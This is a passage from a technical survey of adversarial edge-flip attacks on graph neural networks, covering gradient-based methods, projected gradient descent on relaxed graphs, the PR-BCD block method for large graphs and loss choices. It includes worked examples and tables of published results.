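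If the average covers n nodes including the target, the slope overestimates every insertion by a factor of (n + 1)/n and underestimates every deletion by a factor of n/(n − 1). Together, these errors favour insertion by a factor of (n + 1)/(n − 1), which is 3 for a target with one neighbour, 2 with two neighbours, and 1.1 with twenty.

In this model, the gradient still ranks insertions correctly among themselves, and deletions too. The ranking goes wrong only when the attacker compares insertions with deletions. This may partly explain why GradArgmax did so well on the citation networks, where the test allowed only deletions.

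In a GCN the ranking can go wrong in other ways, because a flip also changes the degree of the node at the other end. The eight-node graph used to illustrate Nettack shows this. The target has two neighbours that support its true class. Node 4 is isolated and node 5 has three leaves. Both nodes and the leaves support the rival class. The slopes below come from the same linear surrogate and account for the changes in degree.

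| Edge flip at the target | Gain predicted by the slope | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Link to node 4 | +0.97 | +0.42 |
| Link to a leaf of node 5 | +0.69 | +0.40 |
| Link to node 5 | +0.68 | +0.46 |
| Delete an existing edge | −0.05 | +0.18 |

The best flip, linking to node 5, ranks third by gradient. Node 4 ranks first because it has no other links, and the slope at zero does not include the drop in weight that occurs when the new edge raises the node's degree. For the deletion, the gradient has the wrong sign because a slight weakening of the edge lowers the degrees at both ends, which gives the remaining support for the true class more weight. The score rises above its starting value only after the edge has lost about half its strength.

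*Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* (2022) argues that a local gradient is unsuitable for measuring a flip's effect. RL-S2V avoids this problem because its reward depends on the victim model's output after the flips.

### Integrated gradients

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, try to reduce the error by averaging slopes. They give the example of the ReLU function, which has a slope of 0 at 0 but rises by 1 between 0 and 1. An integrated gradient is the average of the slopes at m evenly spaced points on the path between two inputs, multiplied by the distance between them.

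If only one entry moves from 0 to 1, the average approaches the exact effect of the flip as m grows. In the small averaging model, 20 steps give 0.411 for the insertion and 0.163 for the deletion, which restores the correct ratio of 2.5. But for a single flip, the attacker could get the exact effect with less computation by running the model once with the edge flipped and once without.

The method saves work only if many edges share a path, so Wu and colleagues vary the whole adjacency matrix at once. They score deletions along a path between a graph with no edges and the current graph, and insertions along a path between the current graph and one in which every pair of nodes is linked. Scoring all the deletions takes m backward passes, and scoring all the insertions takes another m.

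Sharing a path introduces a new error because each edge's score also depends on the other edges being changed. In the averaging model, removing both neighbours raises the model's score by 0.667. The shared path assigns half of this, 0.333, to each deletion, which is twice the 0.167 effect of either deletion alone.

With 20 steps, the two paths take 40 backward passes, while GradArgmax needs one for its first ranking. Wu and colleagues use more steps for targets with low classification margins, until the results are stable. The method also has to store a graph with every pair of nodes linked, which rules out large graphs. To reduce computation, their algorithm computes the scores once and then makes the flips in order, so it does not account for how each flip changes the value of the next.

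IG-FGSM and IG-JSMA apply integrated gradients to two attacks known from image classification. IG-FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, and IG-JSMA uses the gradient of the predicted probability of a class. On 100 random nodes per graph, and with retrained models, ordinary JSMA left 4% of nodes correctly classified on Cora, 6% on CiteSeer and 4% on PolBlogs, while IG-JSMA left 0%, 1% and 1%. The improvement is small because the plain gradient had already fooled the model on nearly every node.

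Wu and colleagues' only evidence for evasion is an example with one target node and a fixed GCN. They removed each edge in turn and recorded the change in the prediction. Removing most edges hardly changed it. Plain gradients assigned some importance to almost all of these edges, while integrated gradients with 20 steps closely matched the measured effects.

### SGA: a small subgraph around the target

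GradArgmax and FGA compute gradients for node pairs across the graph, although most of these pairs cannot affect the target. SGA, the Simplified Gradient-based Attack presented in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, skips most of them. Its surrogate is a two-layer simplified graph convolution, the same linear model that Nettack uses, and the attacker trains it once on the whole graph.

Because this model uses only nodes within two hops of the target, the attacker can run it on that neighbourhood alone and get exactly the same prediction, as long as each node keeps its degree from the full graph. This subgraph by itself would limit the attack to deleting edges, so SGA adds "potential nodes" from the surrogate's second most likely class for the target. The experiments use a version of Cora with 2,485 nodes and seven classes, which gives about 355 potential nodes. SGA computes the gradient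 for a link to each one and keeps only the Δ best, because the attacker can add at most Δ edges.

The loss is the log-probability of the second most probable class minus that of the true class. SGA chooses the second class once, on the clean graph, whereas Nettack finds the strongest rival to the true class again for every candidate flip. In each round, SGA computes the gradients in the subgraph, makes the best flip and updates the subgraph. If the flip links the target to a potential node, that node's neighbours are now two hops from the target, so SGA adds them to the subgraph.

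SGA also divides the logits by a scale factor of 5 before the softmax. The paper's reason is that an overconfident model assigns a probability near 1 to the true class, which makes the gradients vanish. With this loss, however, the softmax cancels out, as it does in Nettack. Dividing by 5 then shrinks all gradients equally and leaves their order unchanged, so the factor can help only with rounding errors.

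The shortlist of potential nodes can discard the best flip. In the eight-node graph with a budget of two, the shortlist would keep node 4 and one leaf but drop node 5, which has a lower slope. No two of the remaining flips at the target raise its score above zero, so SGA fails, while Nettack succeeds with the same budget.

Such failures do not seem to matter much in practice. The experimenters attacked 1,000 random test nodes per graph, changing only edges, with a budget equal to the target's degree. The table shows direct attacks. Time is per target and excludes training the surrogate. Memory covers only the stored graph or subgraph. The last column gives the share of targets that a retrained GCN still classified correctly.

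| Graph | Attack | Time | Memory | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | GradArgmax | 0.188 s | 17 MB | 13.2% |
| CiteSeer | Nettack | 0.722 s | 66 KB | 6.0% |
| CiteSeer | SGA | 0.006 s | 2 KB | 3.8% |
| Cora | GradArgmax | 0.297 s | 23 MB | 32.6% |
| Cora | Nettack | 1.151 s | 66 KB | 2.4% |
| Cora | SGA | 0.011 s | 2 KB | 2.1% |
| PubMed | GradArgmax | 13.856 s | 1,483 MB | 15.8% |
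| PubMed | Nettack | 39.526 s | 769 KB | 3.4% |
| PubMed | SGA | 0.020 s | 4 KB | 2.0% |
| Reddit | SGA | 12.236 s | 14 MB | 5.4% |

Before the attacks, the GCN classified 71.6% of the targets correctly on CiteSeer, 83.5% on Cora, 86.5% on PubMed and 93.6% on Reddit, a network of forum posts with 232,965 nodes and 11.7 million edges. SGA lowered accuracy slightly more than Nettack on each graph where both ran, and on PubMed it was 1,976 times as fast. For influencer attacks on PubMed, SGA was 5,753 times as fast, but the GCN still classified 70.7% of the targets correctly.

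GradArgmax's memory use comes from storing the full adjacency matrix. At four bytes per entry, PubMed's 19,717² entries take up 1,483 MB, which matches the table. Reddit's would take about 217 GB, and GradArgmax ran out of memory on that graph. Nettack needed only 180 MB to store Reddit but did not finish either, presumably because it was too slow.

SGA's speed depends more on how densely connected the target's neighbourhood is than on the graph's size. On a graph with N nodes and average degree d, a direct attack with budget d should be about N/(d² + d) times as fast as Nettack. The formula gives 134 for CiteSeer, close to the measured 120. Reddit has about 12 times as many nodes as PubMed, but SGA took about 600 times as long on it, because the average Reddit node has 100 neighbours and a huge two-hop neighbourhood. The formula omits the initial screening of potential nodes, which takes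 longer on larger graphs.

SGA's large lead over GradArgmax is harder to interpret because no experiment separates the effects of the differences between the two methods. The paper credits SGA's loss, scale factor and concentration on a small subgraph, but it also describes GradArgmax as computing its gradients only once, while SGA recomputes them after every flip.

Unlike Nettack, SGA has no test to keep its changes inconspicuous. The paper instead measures how much each attack alters the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. On Cora, that tendency changed by 0.14% under Nettack, 0.17% under SGA and 0.29% under GradArgmax.

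### From low-degree neighbours to GOttack

Gradient attacks often choose similar neighbours, typically nodes with few links. Zhu and colleagues derived that GradArgmax's slope for a pair of nodes is roughly proportional to 1/√(d_i d_j), which favours such nodes. *GUARD* (2022) reports the same tendency for FGA, SGA and IG-FGSM. On Cora and PubMed, most of the nodes these attacks chose most often had at most two links. Nodes with few links carry more weight in a GCN, but the slope exaggerates their advantage. By this formula, a new link to an isolated node scores ten times as high as one to a hub with 99 links, although the edge weights actually differ by a factor of about seven.

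These patterns can make an attack detectable. Zhu and colleagues detected GradArgmax's changes with up to 98% accuracy using only one measure of the graph around a target, compared with just over 75% for Nettack's. Wu and colleagues found that attacks tend to link papers with few words in common. When they deleted all edges between papers that shared no words and then trained the GCN, it correctly classified 75% of 40 targets on Cora-ML after the IG-JSMA attack, compared with none without the deletion.

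Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *GOttack*, use a node's structural role to decide which candidates to consider. They count how often each node occupies each of 73 positions in connected patterns of up to five nodes. They then look for nodes that occupy two of these positions most often, the end of a five-node chain and the tip of the long arm of a fork. Such nodes tend to lie at the edge of the graph. Alom and colleagues argue that in a homophilic graph, these nodes are likely to belong to a different class from the target.

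This rule came from studying which nodes existing attacks select. Nodes of this type make up 24% of Cora but 60% of the nodes FGA selects first. On CiteSeer, however, they make up 22% of the graph and only 20% of FGA's first selections.

GOttack counts the positions once per graph and considers only edges between the target and nodes of this type. It then flips the edge that gives the highest loss on the linear surrogate, using fast updates like Nettack's. Because it chooses by computing the loss after each flip, GOttack is closer to Nettack restricted to fewer candidate edges, although Alom and colleagues call it a gradient-based method.

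In its designers' poisoning experiments, GOttack had the highest average misclassification rate across 155 tasks and took about 55% as long as the fastest competing attack.

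## Projected gradient descent on a relaxed graph

A greedy gradient attack makes one whole flip at a time. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead adjust all possible flips together using projected gradient descent (PGD), a method already common in attacks on image classifiers. Their white-box evasion attack allows partial flips, improves them over many gradient steps, and turns them into whole flips only at the end.

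### Turning flips into fractions

Xu and colleagues write the changed graph as

A′ = A + C ∘ S

The symmetric matrix S has S_ij = 1 if the attacker flips the pair i, j and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. C gives the sign of each change, with C_ij = +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one. Because S_ij and S_ji describe the same flip, the attack keeps one variable per pair of nodes, or 3,665,278 for Cora, and at most Δ of them may equal 1.

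The relaxation lets each variable take any value from 0 to 1 and requires only that they add up to at most Δ. With a value of 0.6, a missing edge becomes an edge of weight 0.6, and an existing edge keeps a weight of 0.4. A GCN can process such a graph without modification because its formula works for any edge weights. A node's degree is then the sum of its edge weights. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* applies the same relaxation to models that let distant nodes exchange information directly.

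The slope for S_ij is C_ij times the slope for A_ij. Greedy attacks rank flips by this product, so PGD and a greedy attack begin with the same ranking if both start from the clean graph. The greedy attack then makes the top flip in full. PGD instead raises many variables a little and recomputes the slopes with all of these partial flips in place, so a flip that looked promising at first can lose its value later.

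The attacker minimizes the sum of a loss f_i over the nodes. Xu and colleagues tested two losses, where Z_ic is the probability that the model gives class c at node i and y is the node's true class:

- cross-entropy (CE): f_i = log Z_iy
- Carlini-Wagner (CW): f_i = max( Z_iy − max_{c≠y} Z_ic , −κ )

The CE loss is the training loss with its sign reversed. The CW loss, adapted from Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers, is the classification margin in probabilities, with a floor at −κ. If κ is 0, the attacker gains nothing more from a node once the model misclassifies it. The CE loss has no floor, so the attacker can keep lowering it on nodes that are already misclassified. Geisler and colleagues later designed losses that make better use of a shared budget.

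Each iteration takes a gradient step, a = s − η∇f(s), where s is the list of flip variables and η is the step size. Because a may contain values outside [0, 1] or exceed the budget, the attack then projects it, which means replacing it with the closest list that meets both constraints.

### Projecting back onto the budget

The projection solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ½ Σ (s_i − a_i)²  subject to  0 ≤ s_i ≤ 1 and Σ s_i ≤ Δ

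The budget is the only condition that connects the variables. To separate them, the derivation charges a price μ ≥ 0 for each unit of budget and minimizes

Σ [ ½ (s_i − a_i)² + μ s_i ] − μΔ

Each variable now has its own problem. Setting the derivative s_i − a_i + μ to zero gives s_i = a_i − μ. The function is a parabola, so if this value lies outside the interval, the best permitted value is the nearer end. The solution is therefore

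s_i = clip( a_i − μ )

where clip replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

If clipping the entries of a is enough to bring their total within the budget Δ, then μ = 0. Otherwise, the closest permitted list uses the whole budget, so μ must satisfy Σ clip(a_i − μ) = Δ.

No simple formula gives μ, but the total of the clipped values never rises as μ grows, so bisection can find μ. The search starts with an interval that must contain μ, from min(a) − 1, where every clipped value is 1, to max(a), where every clipped value is 0. The attack computes the total at the midpoint, keeps the half where the total reaches Δ, and repeats.

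Suppose three candidate flips have the values (0.9, 0.7, 0.2) after a gradient step, and the budget is 1. Their total is 1.8, so the projection has to reduce it. Bisection starts with the interval from −0.8 to 0.9:

| μ | Clipped values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85, 0.65, 0.15 | 1.65, too high |
| 0.475 | 0.425, 0.225, 0 | 0.65, too low |
| 0.2625 | 0.6375, 0.4375, 0 | 1.075, too high |
| … | … | … |
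| 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1 |

Eleven halvings determine μ to within 0.001. The projected list is (0.6, 0.4, 0). Dividing all three values by 1.8 would also meet the budget, but the result, (0.50, 0.39, 0.11), is farther from the original list. Subtraction also removes the weakest candidate.

Once the budget is full, each projection lowers every variable by the same amount, μ, so a flip keeps its value only if its gradient step offsets this decrease. Geisler and colleagues point out that, with the CW loss at κ = 0, the flips responsible for misclassifying a node stop receiving gradient as soon as the node is misclassified, but still lose μ at each projection. After some iterations the model may classify the node correctly again, and the prediction can go back and forth.

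### Sampling whole flips

After the last iteration, the attack treats each fraction as the probability of a flip. It draws K random sets of whole flips, discards those over budget, and keeps the set with the lowest loss.

For the projected list (0.6, 0.4, 0), one draw has four possible outcomes:

| Flips drawn | Probability | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 0.6 flip | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | Yes |
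| Only the 0.4 flip | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Yes |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | No |

A draw contains no flips with probability 0.24, one with probability 0.52, and two with probability 0.24. The average is one flip, so the projection enforces the budget only on average. The attack therefore still has to check each draw.

Repeated sampling also lets the attack compare alternatives on real graphs. With K = 20, the number Xu and colleagues used, the 0.4 flip has about a 97% chance of appearing alone in at least one draw. If it does more damage than the 0.6 flip when each is applied in full, the sampling will usually show this.

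With a large budget, 20 draws cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations. Suppose the fractions are all small and add up to the budget of 271 flips. The number of flips per draw then has a standard deviation of about 16, so roughly half of the draws exceed the budget, and a typical valid draw leaves about 13 flips unused. Fewer flips go unused if most fractions end up close to 0 or 1.

Later implementations changed the sampling step. Geisler and colleagues add one candidate made up of the Δ flips with the highest fractions, which guarantees at least one valid result. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) compares 100 samples that all obey the budget.

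### Results on Cora and CiteSeer

Xu and colleagues trained a GCN with 140 labelled nodes on Cora and 120 on CiteSeer, and measured its misclassification rate on 1,000 test nodes. The attacker could make edge flips numbering up to 5% of the graph's edge count, or about 271 flips on Cora and 237 on CiteSeer. PGD ran for 200 iterations with a step size of 200/√t at iteration t. They repeated each test on five random splits. For the test nodes, the attacks used labels predicted by a separately trained model instead of the true labels.

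They compared PGD with three other attacks:

- DICE, short for "delete edges internally, connect externally", removes links within classes and adds links between them, without using the model's gradients.
- Meta-Self, a version of the poisoning attack Metattack, uses gradients that take retraining into account.
- The greedy attack is Meta-Self without the retraining.

The table gives the misclassification rates in percent for the fixed GCN.

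| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD with CE loss | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD with CW loss | 27.8 | 37.1 |

On Cora, PGD with the CE loss caused 98 additional errors among the 1,000 test nodes, compared with 70 for the greedy attack and 7 for DICE. DICE's small effect shows that links between classes do little harm when the attacker scatters them over the graph. The greedy attack is the fairest comparison for PGD, because Meta-Self is designed for settings where the model is retrained, which doesn't happen here.

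Xu and colleagues also offer a min-max variant for models that the defender retrains, which alternates between updating the flips and the model's weights. But Mujkanovic and colleagues report that reusing flips from an evasion attack works better.

Larger budgets brought diminishing returns in a separate set of runs on Cora. PGD with the CE loss raised the misclassification rate from 18.1% to 27.9% with a budget of 5% of the edges, to 32.7% with 10%, to 36.7% with 15% and to 40.2% with 20%, so the first 5% raised the rate about as much as the next 10%.

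Xu and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, which trains the model on graphs that the attack keeps changing. Against a 5% attack on Cora, this reduced the misclassification rate from 28.0% to 22.0%. But under a 10% attack, a model trained against 5% attacks misclassified 32.1% of nodes, almost as many as the ordinary model. Mujkanovic and colleagues attribute gains like this to additional techniques such as self-training, where a model learns from its own predicted labels.

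### Does PGD really beat greedy search?

PGD's lead over the greedy attack is less certain than the table suggests. Geisler and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a GCN for Cora ML, again with a budget of 5% of the edges. The model's accuracy was 82.7% without an attack. With the CE loss, the greedy attack reduced it to 77.1% and PGD reduced it to 76.7%. With the best loss for each attack, the greedy attack was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 71.3%, compared with 72.6% for PGD. The choice of loss mattered more than the choice between greedy search and PGD.

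In contrast, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that PGD was the dominant global evasion attack across a GCN and seven defended models. But their simpler gradient attack computed one gradient on the clean graph and made all its flips at once, so it could not account for how earlier flips changed the gradient. A greedy attack that recomputes the gradient after every flip is a stronger baseline.

PGD has a practical advantage when the budget is large, because its number of iterations does not depend on the budget. A greedy attack that recomputes its gradient after every flip needs 271 gradients for 271 flips. But one greedy run also provides the attack for every smaller budget, since the attacker can stop early, whereas the attacker must rerun PGD for each budget.

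### Why the percentages differ from Nettack's

The GCN classified 72% of Cora's test nodes correctly after PGD, but only 1% of the targets on Cora-ML after Nettack. This difference does not show that PGD is the weaker attack, because Nettack had a much larger budget per node. Xu and colleagues ran PGD as a global attack, with 271 flips for 1,000 test nodes, or about one flip for every four nodes. Nettack had a separate budget for each target, which allowed up to two more changes than the target had neighbours.

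Xu and colleagues counted all test nodes, including the 18.2% that the GCN misclassified before the attack, while Zügner and colleagues chose only targets that their surrogate classified correctly. The Nettack figure also comes from retrained models.

PGD becomes a local attack if the loss covers only the target and the attacker may flip only the target's edges. All other flip variables stay at zero, which leaves 2,707 variables for one target in Cora. The published formula for this restriction sets S to zero in the row of every node that isn't a target. Taken literally, this would forbid every flip when there is only one target, because S is symmetric and each flip also appears in the other node's row. The accompanying text makes clear that the formula is meant to require at least one end of each flipped pair to be a target.

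In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran PGD in both forms against GCNs on Cora ML. Their results show how much the setting matters. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the budget as a share of all edges for the global attack and of the target's degree for the local one.

| Budget | Global attack | Local attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 82.7 |
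| 5% | 75.3 | – |
| 20% | 60.9 | 40.7 |
| 40% | 48.4 | – |
| 50% | – | 12.0 |
| 100% | – | 2.7 |

The same percentage allows different numbers of flips per node under global and local budgets. A graph whose nodes have d neighbours on average has d/2 edges per node, because each edge belongs to two nodes. A global budget of 5% of the edges therefore allows d/40 flips per node, while a local budget of 100% of the target's degree allows d flips for an average target, or 40 times as many.

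Global results also depend on the number of test nodes. In *Poisoning × Evasion*, Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023) attacked a GCN with a fixed budget of 5% of the edges and varied the size of the test set. They used PR-BCD, a version of PGD that needs far less memory. The attack reduced accuracy to zero with very few test nodes and became much weaker as the test set grew. With 10% of Cora's nodes in the test set, accuracy fell from 78% to 41%. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 test nodes, or 37% of the graph, so their smaller drop is partly due to spreading a similar budget over more nodes.

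For attacks on a single target node, the relaxation may not be worth using. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested a greedy brute-force attack, which tries each possible edge flip at the target or its neighbours on the victim model itself, makes the best one and repeats. It was the most effective local attack in their experiments, and PGD and Nettack rarely beat it.

### What the relaxation loses

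The relaxed problem allows every whole-flip solution and many others, so its best value for the attacker is at least as good as that of the best real attack. The gap can be large enough to mislead the search. The averaging model used earlier to show the error in a slope also shows this gap. In that model, adding a neighbour with value +1 raised the target's score by 0.417.

With two separate targets of this kind, each with its own possible new neighbour, the attacker may have a budget of only one flip. Half an edge raises a target's score by 0.238, more than half the 0.417 gained from a whole edge. The best relaxed solution therefore adds half an edge to each target, for a total gain of 0.476, which no real attack can achieve. Sampling recovers the best real solution in this small case, but when one target is slightly easier to attack than the other, the relaxed solution does not show which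 to choose.

For deletions, by contrast, a search that increases both variables together underestimates the effect of one whole deletion. Fully deleting one neighbour raises the score by 0.167, while half a deletion at each of the two targets raises it by only 0.133 in total.

In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in a trained model. They measured the loss while gradually flipping two edges. In some cases the gradient indicated that a flip would lower the loss, but the completed flip raised it. In others, each flip alone lowered the loss, but both together raised it. PGD partly accounts for such interactions because it computes each gradient with many partial flips in place, but each step still relies on slopes at a single point. The paper's attack, which searches over whole flips without gradients, lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than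 the best earlier attack.

An attacker can measure the error that sampling introduces by comparing the attack objective on the relaxed graph with the objective on the sampled one, and Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this error. A small error means that sampling did little harm, but the search may still have missed the best flips, because gradient steps can settle on a poor relaxed solution.

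### Memory grows with the square of the graph

Like GradArgmax, a global PGD attack computes a gradient for every pair of nodes, linked or not. It therefore cannot use the sparse storage that makes large graphs manageable, and its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes.

PubMed's dense adjacency matrix takes up only about 1.5 GB, but Geisler and colleagues put the total for an attack at around 20 GB once gradients and intermediate results are included. For ogbn-arxiv, the dense matrix alone would take up 115 GB, compared with 23 MB in sparse form. If the rest of the memory use grew in proportion, the attack would need about 1.5 TB. Geisler and colleagues' PR-BCD attack avoids this by working on a small random part of the matrix at a time.

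## PR-BCD: attacks on very large graphs

Almost all the flip variables that PGD stores end up at zero, because the budget allows so few flips. In 2021, Geisler and colleagues used this fact to remove the memory limit with Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), an attack that stores only a small random block of the variables at a time. It otherwise works like PGD, as a white-box evasion attack with fractional flips and the same projection onto the budget.

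### One random block at a time

1. Draw b random pairs of nodes and set their flip variables to practically zero.
2. Run the victim model on the graph with all current partial flips, and compute the gradient for these b variables only.
3. Take a gradient step and project the result onto the budget.
4. Keep the pairs whose values are still above zero and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the block would survive, drop the weakest pairs until half of it is free.
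5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Stop redrawing and fine-tune the block with shrinking steps.
7. Take the values from the round with the highest loss and sample whole flips from them, as in PGD.

The projection does the sorting, because it pushes weak flips down to zero and so makes room for new candidates.

On ogbn-arxiv, Geisler and colleagues used a block of 10 million pairs and ran 500 rounds, the last 100 for fine-tuning. Each redraw replaces at least half of the block, so the attack examines roughly an eighth to a quarter of the 14 billion possible flips. On Products, a graph of 2.4 million items sold on Amazon, the same settings cover at most 0.13% of about three trillion pairs.

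The method therefore assumes, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues note, that searching only a random subset of node pairs weakens the attack only slightly. This is plausible because the attacker needs many good flips rather than the best ones. Even 0.13% of the pairs gives each item in Products about 3,300 possible partners, many of which will belong to other classes.

The block size b matters more on large graphs. On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as well as dense PGD over a wide range of block sizes, and sometimes better. On larger graphs, smaller blocks weakened the attack more, though running more rounds helped. Erdogan and colleagues varied the block size in attacks on a GCN with 125 rounds and a budget of 5% of the edges. Very small blocks weakened the attack, but increasing the block size helped little once the search could cover a large part of the matrix.

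Geisler and colleagues also offer a greedy version, GR-BCD. In each round, it draws a new block and makes the flips with the largest gradients in full. It spreads the budget evenly over the rounds, so with a budget of 5,000 flips and 500 rounds, it makes ten flips per round. GR-BCD needs no step size, and its block only has to hold one round's flips, whereas PR-BCD's block must be larger than the entire budget. However, GR-BCD rarely reverses a flip, so early mistakes tend to remain.

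### Memory and the largest graphs

PR-BCD's memory use, on top of what the victim model needs, grows with b and not with the square of the number of nodes. These are the figures for a global attack on a GCN:

| Graph | Possible flips | Block size | Peak GPU memory | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 3.9 million | 1 million | 0.34 GB | 0.12 s |
| PubMed | 194 million | 2.5 million | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s |
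| ogbn-arxiv | 14.3 billion | 10 million | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s |

Geisler and colleagues extrapolate that dense PGD would need about 1 TB of memory on ogbn-arxiv. For PR-BCD on the same graph, they report in the main text that training and attack together take under two minutes, but they also give a time of 1.55 seconds per round, which comes to about 13 minutes for 500 rounds. The longer time includes preparing the data and processing the results.

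Products is the largest graph on which they ran a global attack. Its dense adjacency matrix would take up 24 TB. The victim model became the bottleneck, because training a three-layer GCN alone took almost 30 GB of memory. To fit the attack onto a 32 GB graphics card, they discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them when computing the gradient.

For local attacks they went up to Papers100M, a citation graph with 111 million nodes and 1.6 billion edges. A GCN was no longer practical at this size, so the victim was PPRGo, a model designed for huge graphs. PPRGo passes each node's features through a small neural network and then takes a single weighted sum for the target. The weights come from the target's row of the personalized PageRank matrix

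Π = α · ( I − (1 − α) D⁻¹A )⁻¹

where D contains the node degrees. Entry Π_vu is the probability of finding a random walker at node u if the walker starts at v and jumps back to v with probability α at each step. PPRGo keeps only the k largest entries in each row, so a prediction takes the same amount of work however large the graph is.

An attacker who changes only the target's own links changes a single row of D⁻¹A. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates a matrix's inverse after a one-row change without inverting the matrix again, so the attack can compute gradients through the PageRank weights efficiently. With a block of 2,500 possible links, the attack on Papers100M used less than 3 GB and took about 15 seconds per round.

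*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts the block method to graphs in which two nodes can share several edges. A full PGD attack on such a graph needs a variable for every combination of edge and node, which is too many for real-world graphs. The adapted attack works on a random subset of edges and, for each edge, a random subset of nodes.

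### Losses that waste the budget

The loss that a global attack maximizes determines which nodes the shared budget goes to. Geisler and colleagues' second result is that the two standard losses often lead to a bad choice of nodes.

Cross-entropy (CE) grows fastest at nodes where the true class already has a low probability. An attack that maximizes it can therefore use much of its budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. The clearest evidence comes from a one-layer GCN on a directed graph, where each changed edge affects exactly one node. With a budget of 1% of the edges on PubMed, much of the budget went to misclassified nodes. In some PGD runs, accuracy fell at first but then recovered almost to its level before the attack, while the loss kept rising.

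The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, computed here from logits and floored at zero, gives no weight to misclassified nodes but the same weight to all correctly classified ones, however confident the model is about them. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on nodes the model classifies very confidently and doesn't change any predictions.

Geisler and colleagues conclude that a loss for global attacks should have two properties:

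- It has zero gradient at nodes that are already misclassified.
- Among correctly classified nodes, its gradient is strongest at those closest to the decision boundary, where the margin is zero.

They prove that greedily attacking nodes in the order set by such a loss misclassifies as many nodes as the budget allows, under two simplifying assumptions. The attacked nodes' neighbourhoods must not overlap, and the number of flips needed to misclassify a node must depend only on its margin and grow with it. Since every misclassified node counts the same, the attacker should start with the nodes that need the fewest flips, which are those with the smallest margins.

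Masked cross-entropy (MCE) has both properties when there are two classes. It is the ordinary cross-entropy averaged over V⁺, the set of nodes that the model still classifies correctly:

MCE = −(1/|V⁺|) · Σ_{i∈V⁺} log p_i

where p_i is the probability of node i's true class. MCE works well in greedy attacks but hardly improves PGD, probably because its zero gradient at misclassified nodes lets predictions switch back and forth, as with the CW loss.

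For PGD and PR-BCD, Geisler and colleagues therefore relax the first property. The loss may continue to reward pushing a node past the boundary, as long as the reward levels off. Their choice is the tanh margin:

tanh( max_{c≠y} z_c − z_y )

where z_c is the logit of class c and y is the true class. The hyperbolic tangent is steep around zero and flat at both ends, so the attack concentrates on nodes near the boundary, on either side of it.

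Three nodes in a two-class problem show the difference. Their probability margins are −0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, so their true classes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.95. The table shows how fast each loss grows as the logit of a node's true class falls. The MCE values omit the averaging factor, which is the same for every node.

| Loss | Margin −0.5 | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.9 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
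| CE | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.05 | the node already misclassified |
| CW | 0 | 1 | 1 | the other two equally |
| MCE | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | the node with margin 0.1 |
| tanh margin | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.01 | the node with margin 0.1 |

Suppose every flip lowers the true class's logit by 0.5. The node with margin 0.1 then needs one flip to be misclassified, and the node with margin 0.9 needs six. If the attack can make only one flip, it targets the first node with CE and may target the third with CW, and neither choice causes a new misclassification. With MCE or the tanh margin, it targets the second node, which the model then misclassifies.

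The next table shows how much the choice of loss affects a GCN's accuracy on Cora ML under the dense attacks. Accuracy is in percent and was 82.7% before the attack. The budget is a share of the edges.

| Loss | Greedy, 1% | Greedy, 10% | PGD, 1% | PGD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 81.4 | 73.6 | 81.5 | 72.0 |
| CW | 81.4 | 70.9 | 81.8 | 75.1 |
| MCE | 79.5 | 64.1 | 80.8 | 73.6 |
| tanh margin | 80.1 | 65.3 | 79.7 | 66.2 |

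With a 1% budget, the best loss lowers accuracy about two and a half times as much as cross-entropy (CE). With a 10% budget, it lowers accuracy twice as much as CE in the greedy attack and one and a half times as much in PGD. The advantage shrinks because an attacker with a larger budget has less need to be selective.

The new losses are not always more effective than CE. Geisler and colleagues applied flips computed on a GCN to a defended version of PPRGo. With a PGD budget of 25%, CE left that model with an accuracy of 69.2%, while the tanh margin left it with 73.9%. This may be because flips that only just fool the GCN are not enough to fool a more robust model.

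### How far accuracy fell

For the main comparison, Geisler and colleagues used MCE in the greedy attacks and the tanh margin in PGD and PR-BCD. They ran the dense attacks only on the two smallest graphs. This table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent under an attack budget of 10% of the edges.

| Graph | No attack | DICE | Dense greedy | GR-BCD | Dense PGD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 82.7 | 80.9 | 64.1 | 62.2 | 66.2 | 64.5 |
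| CiteSeer | 71.6 | 70.2 | 57.4 | 55.0 | 59.4 | 56.8 |
| PubMed | 78.1 | 75.1 | – | 59.2 | – | 62.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.6 | 67.1 | – | 29.2 | – | 23.5 |
| Products | 75.1 | 68.8 | – | 53.8 | – | 46.5 |

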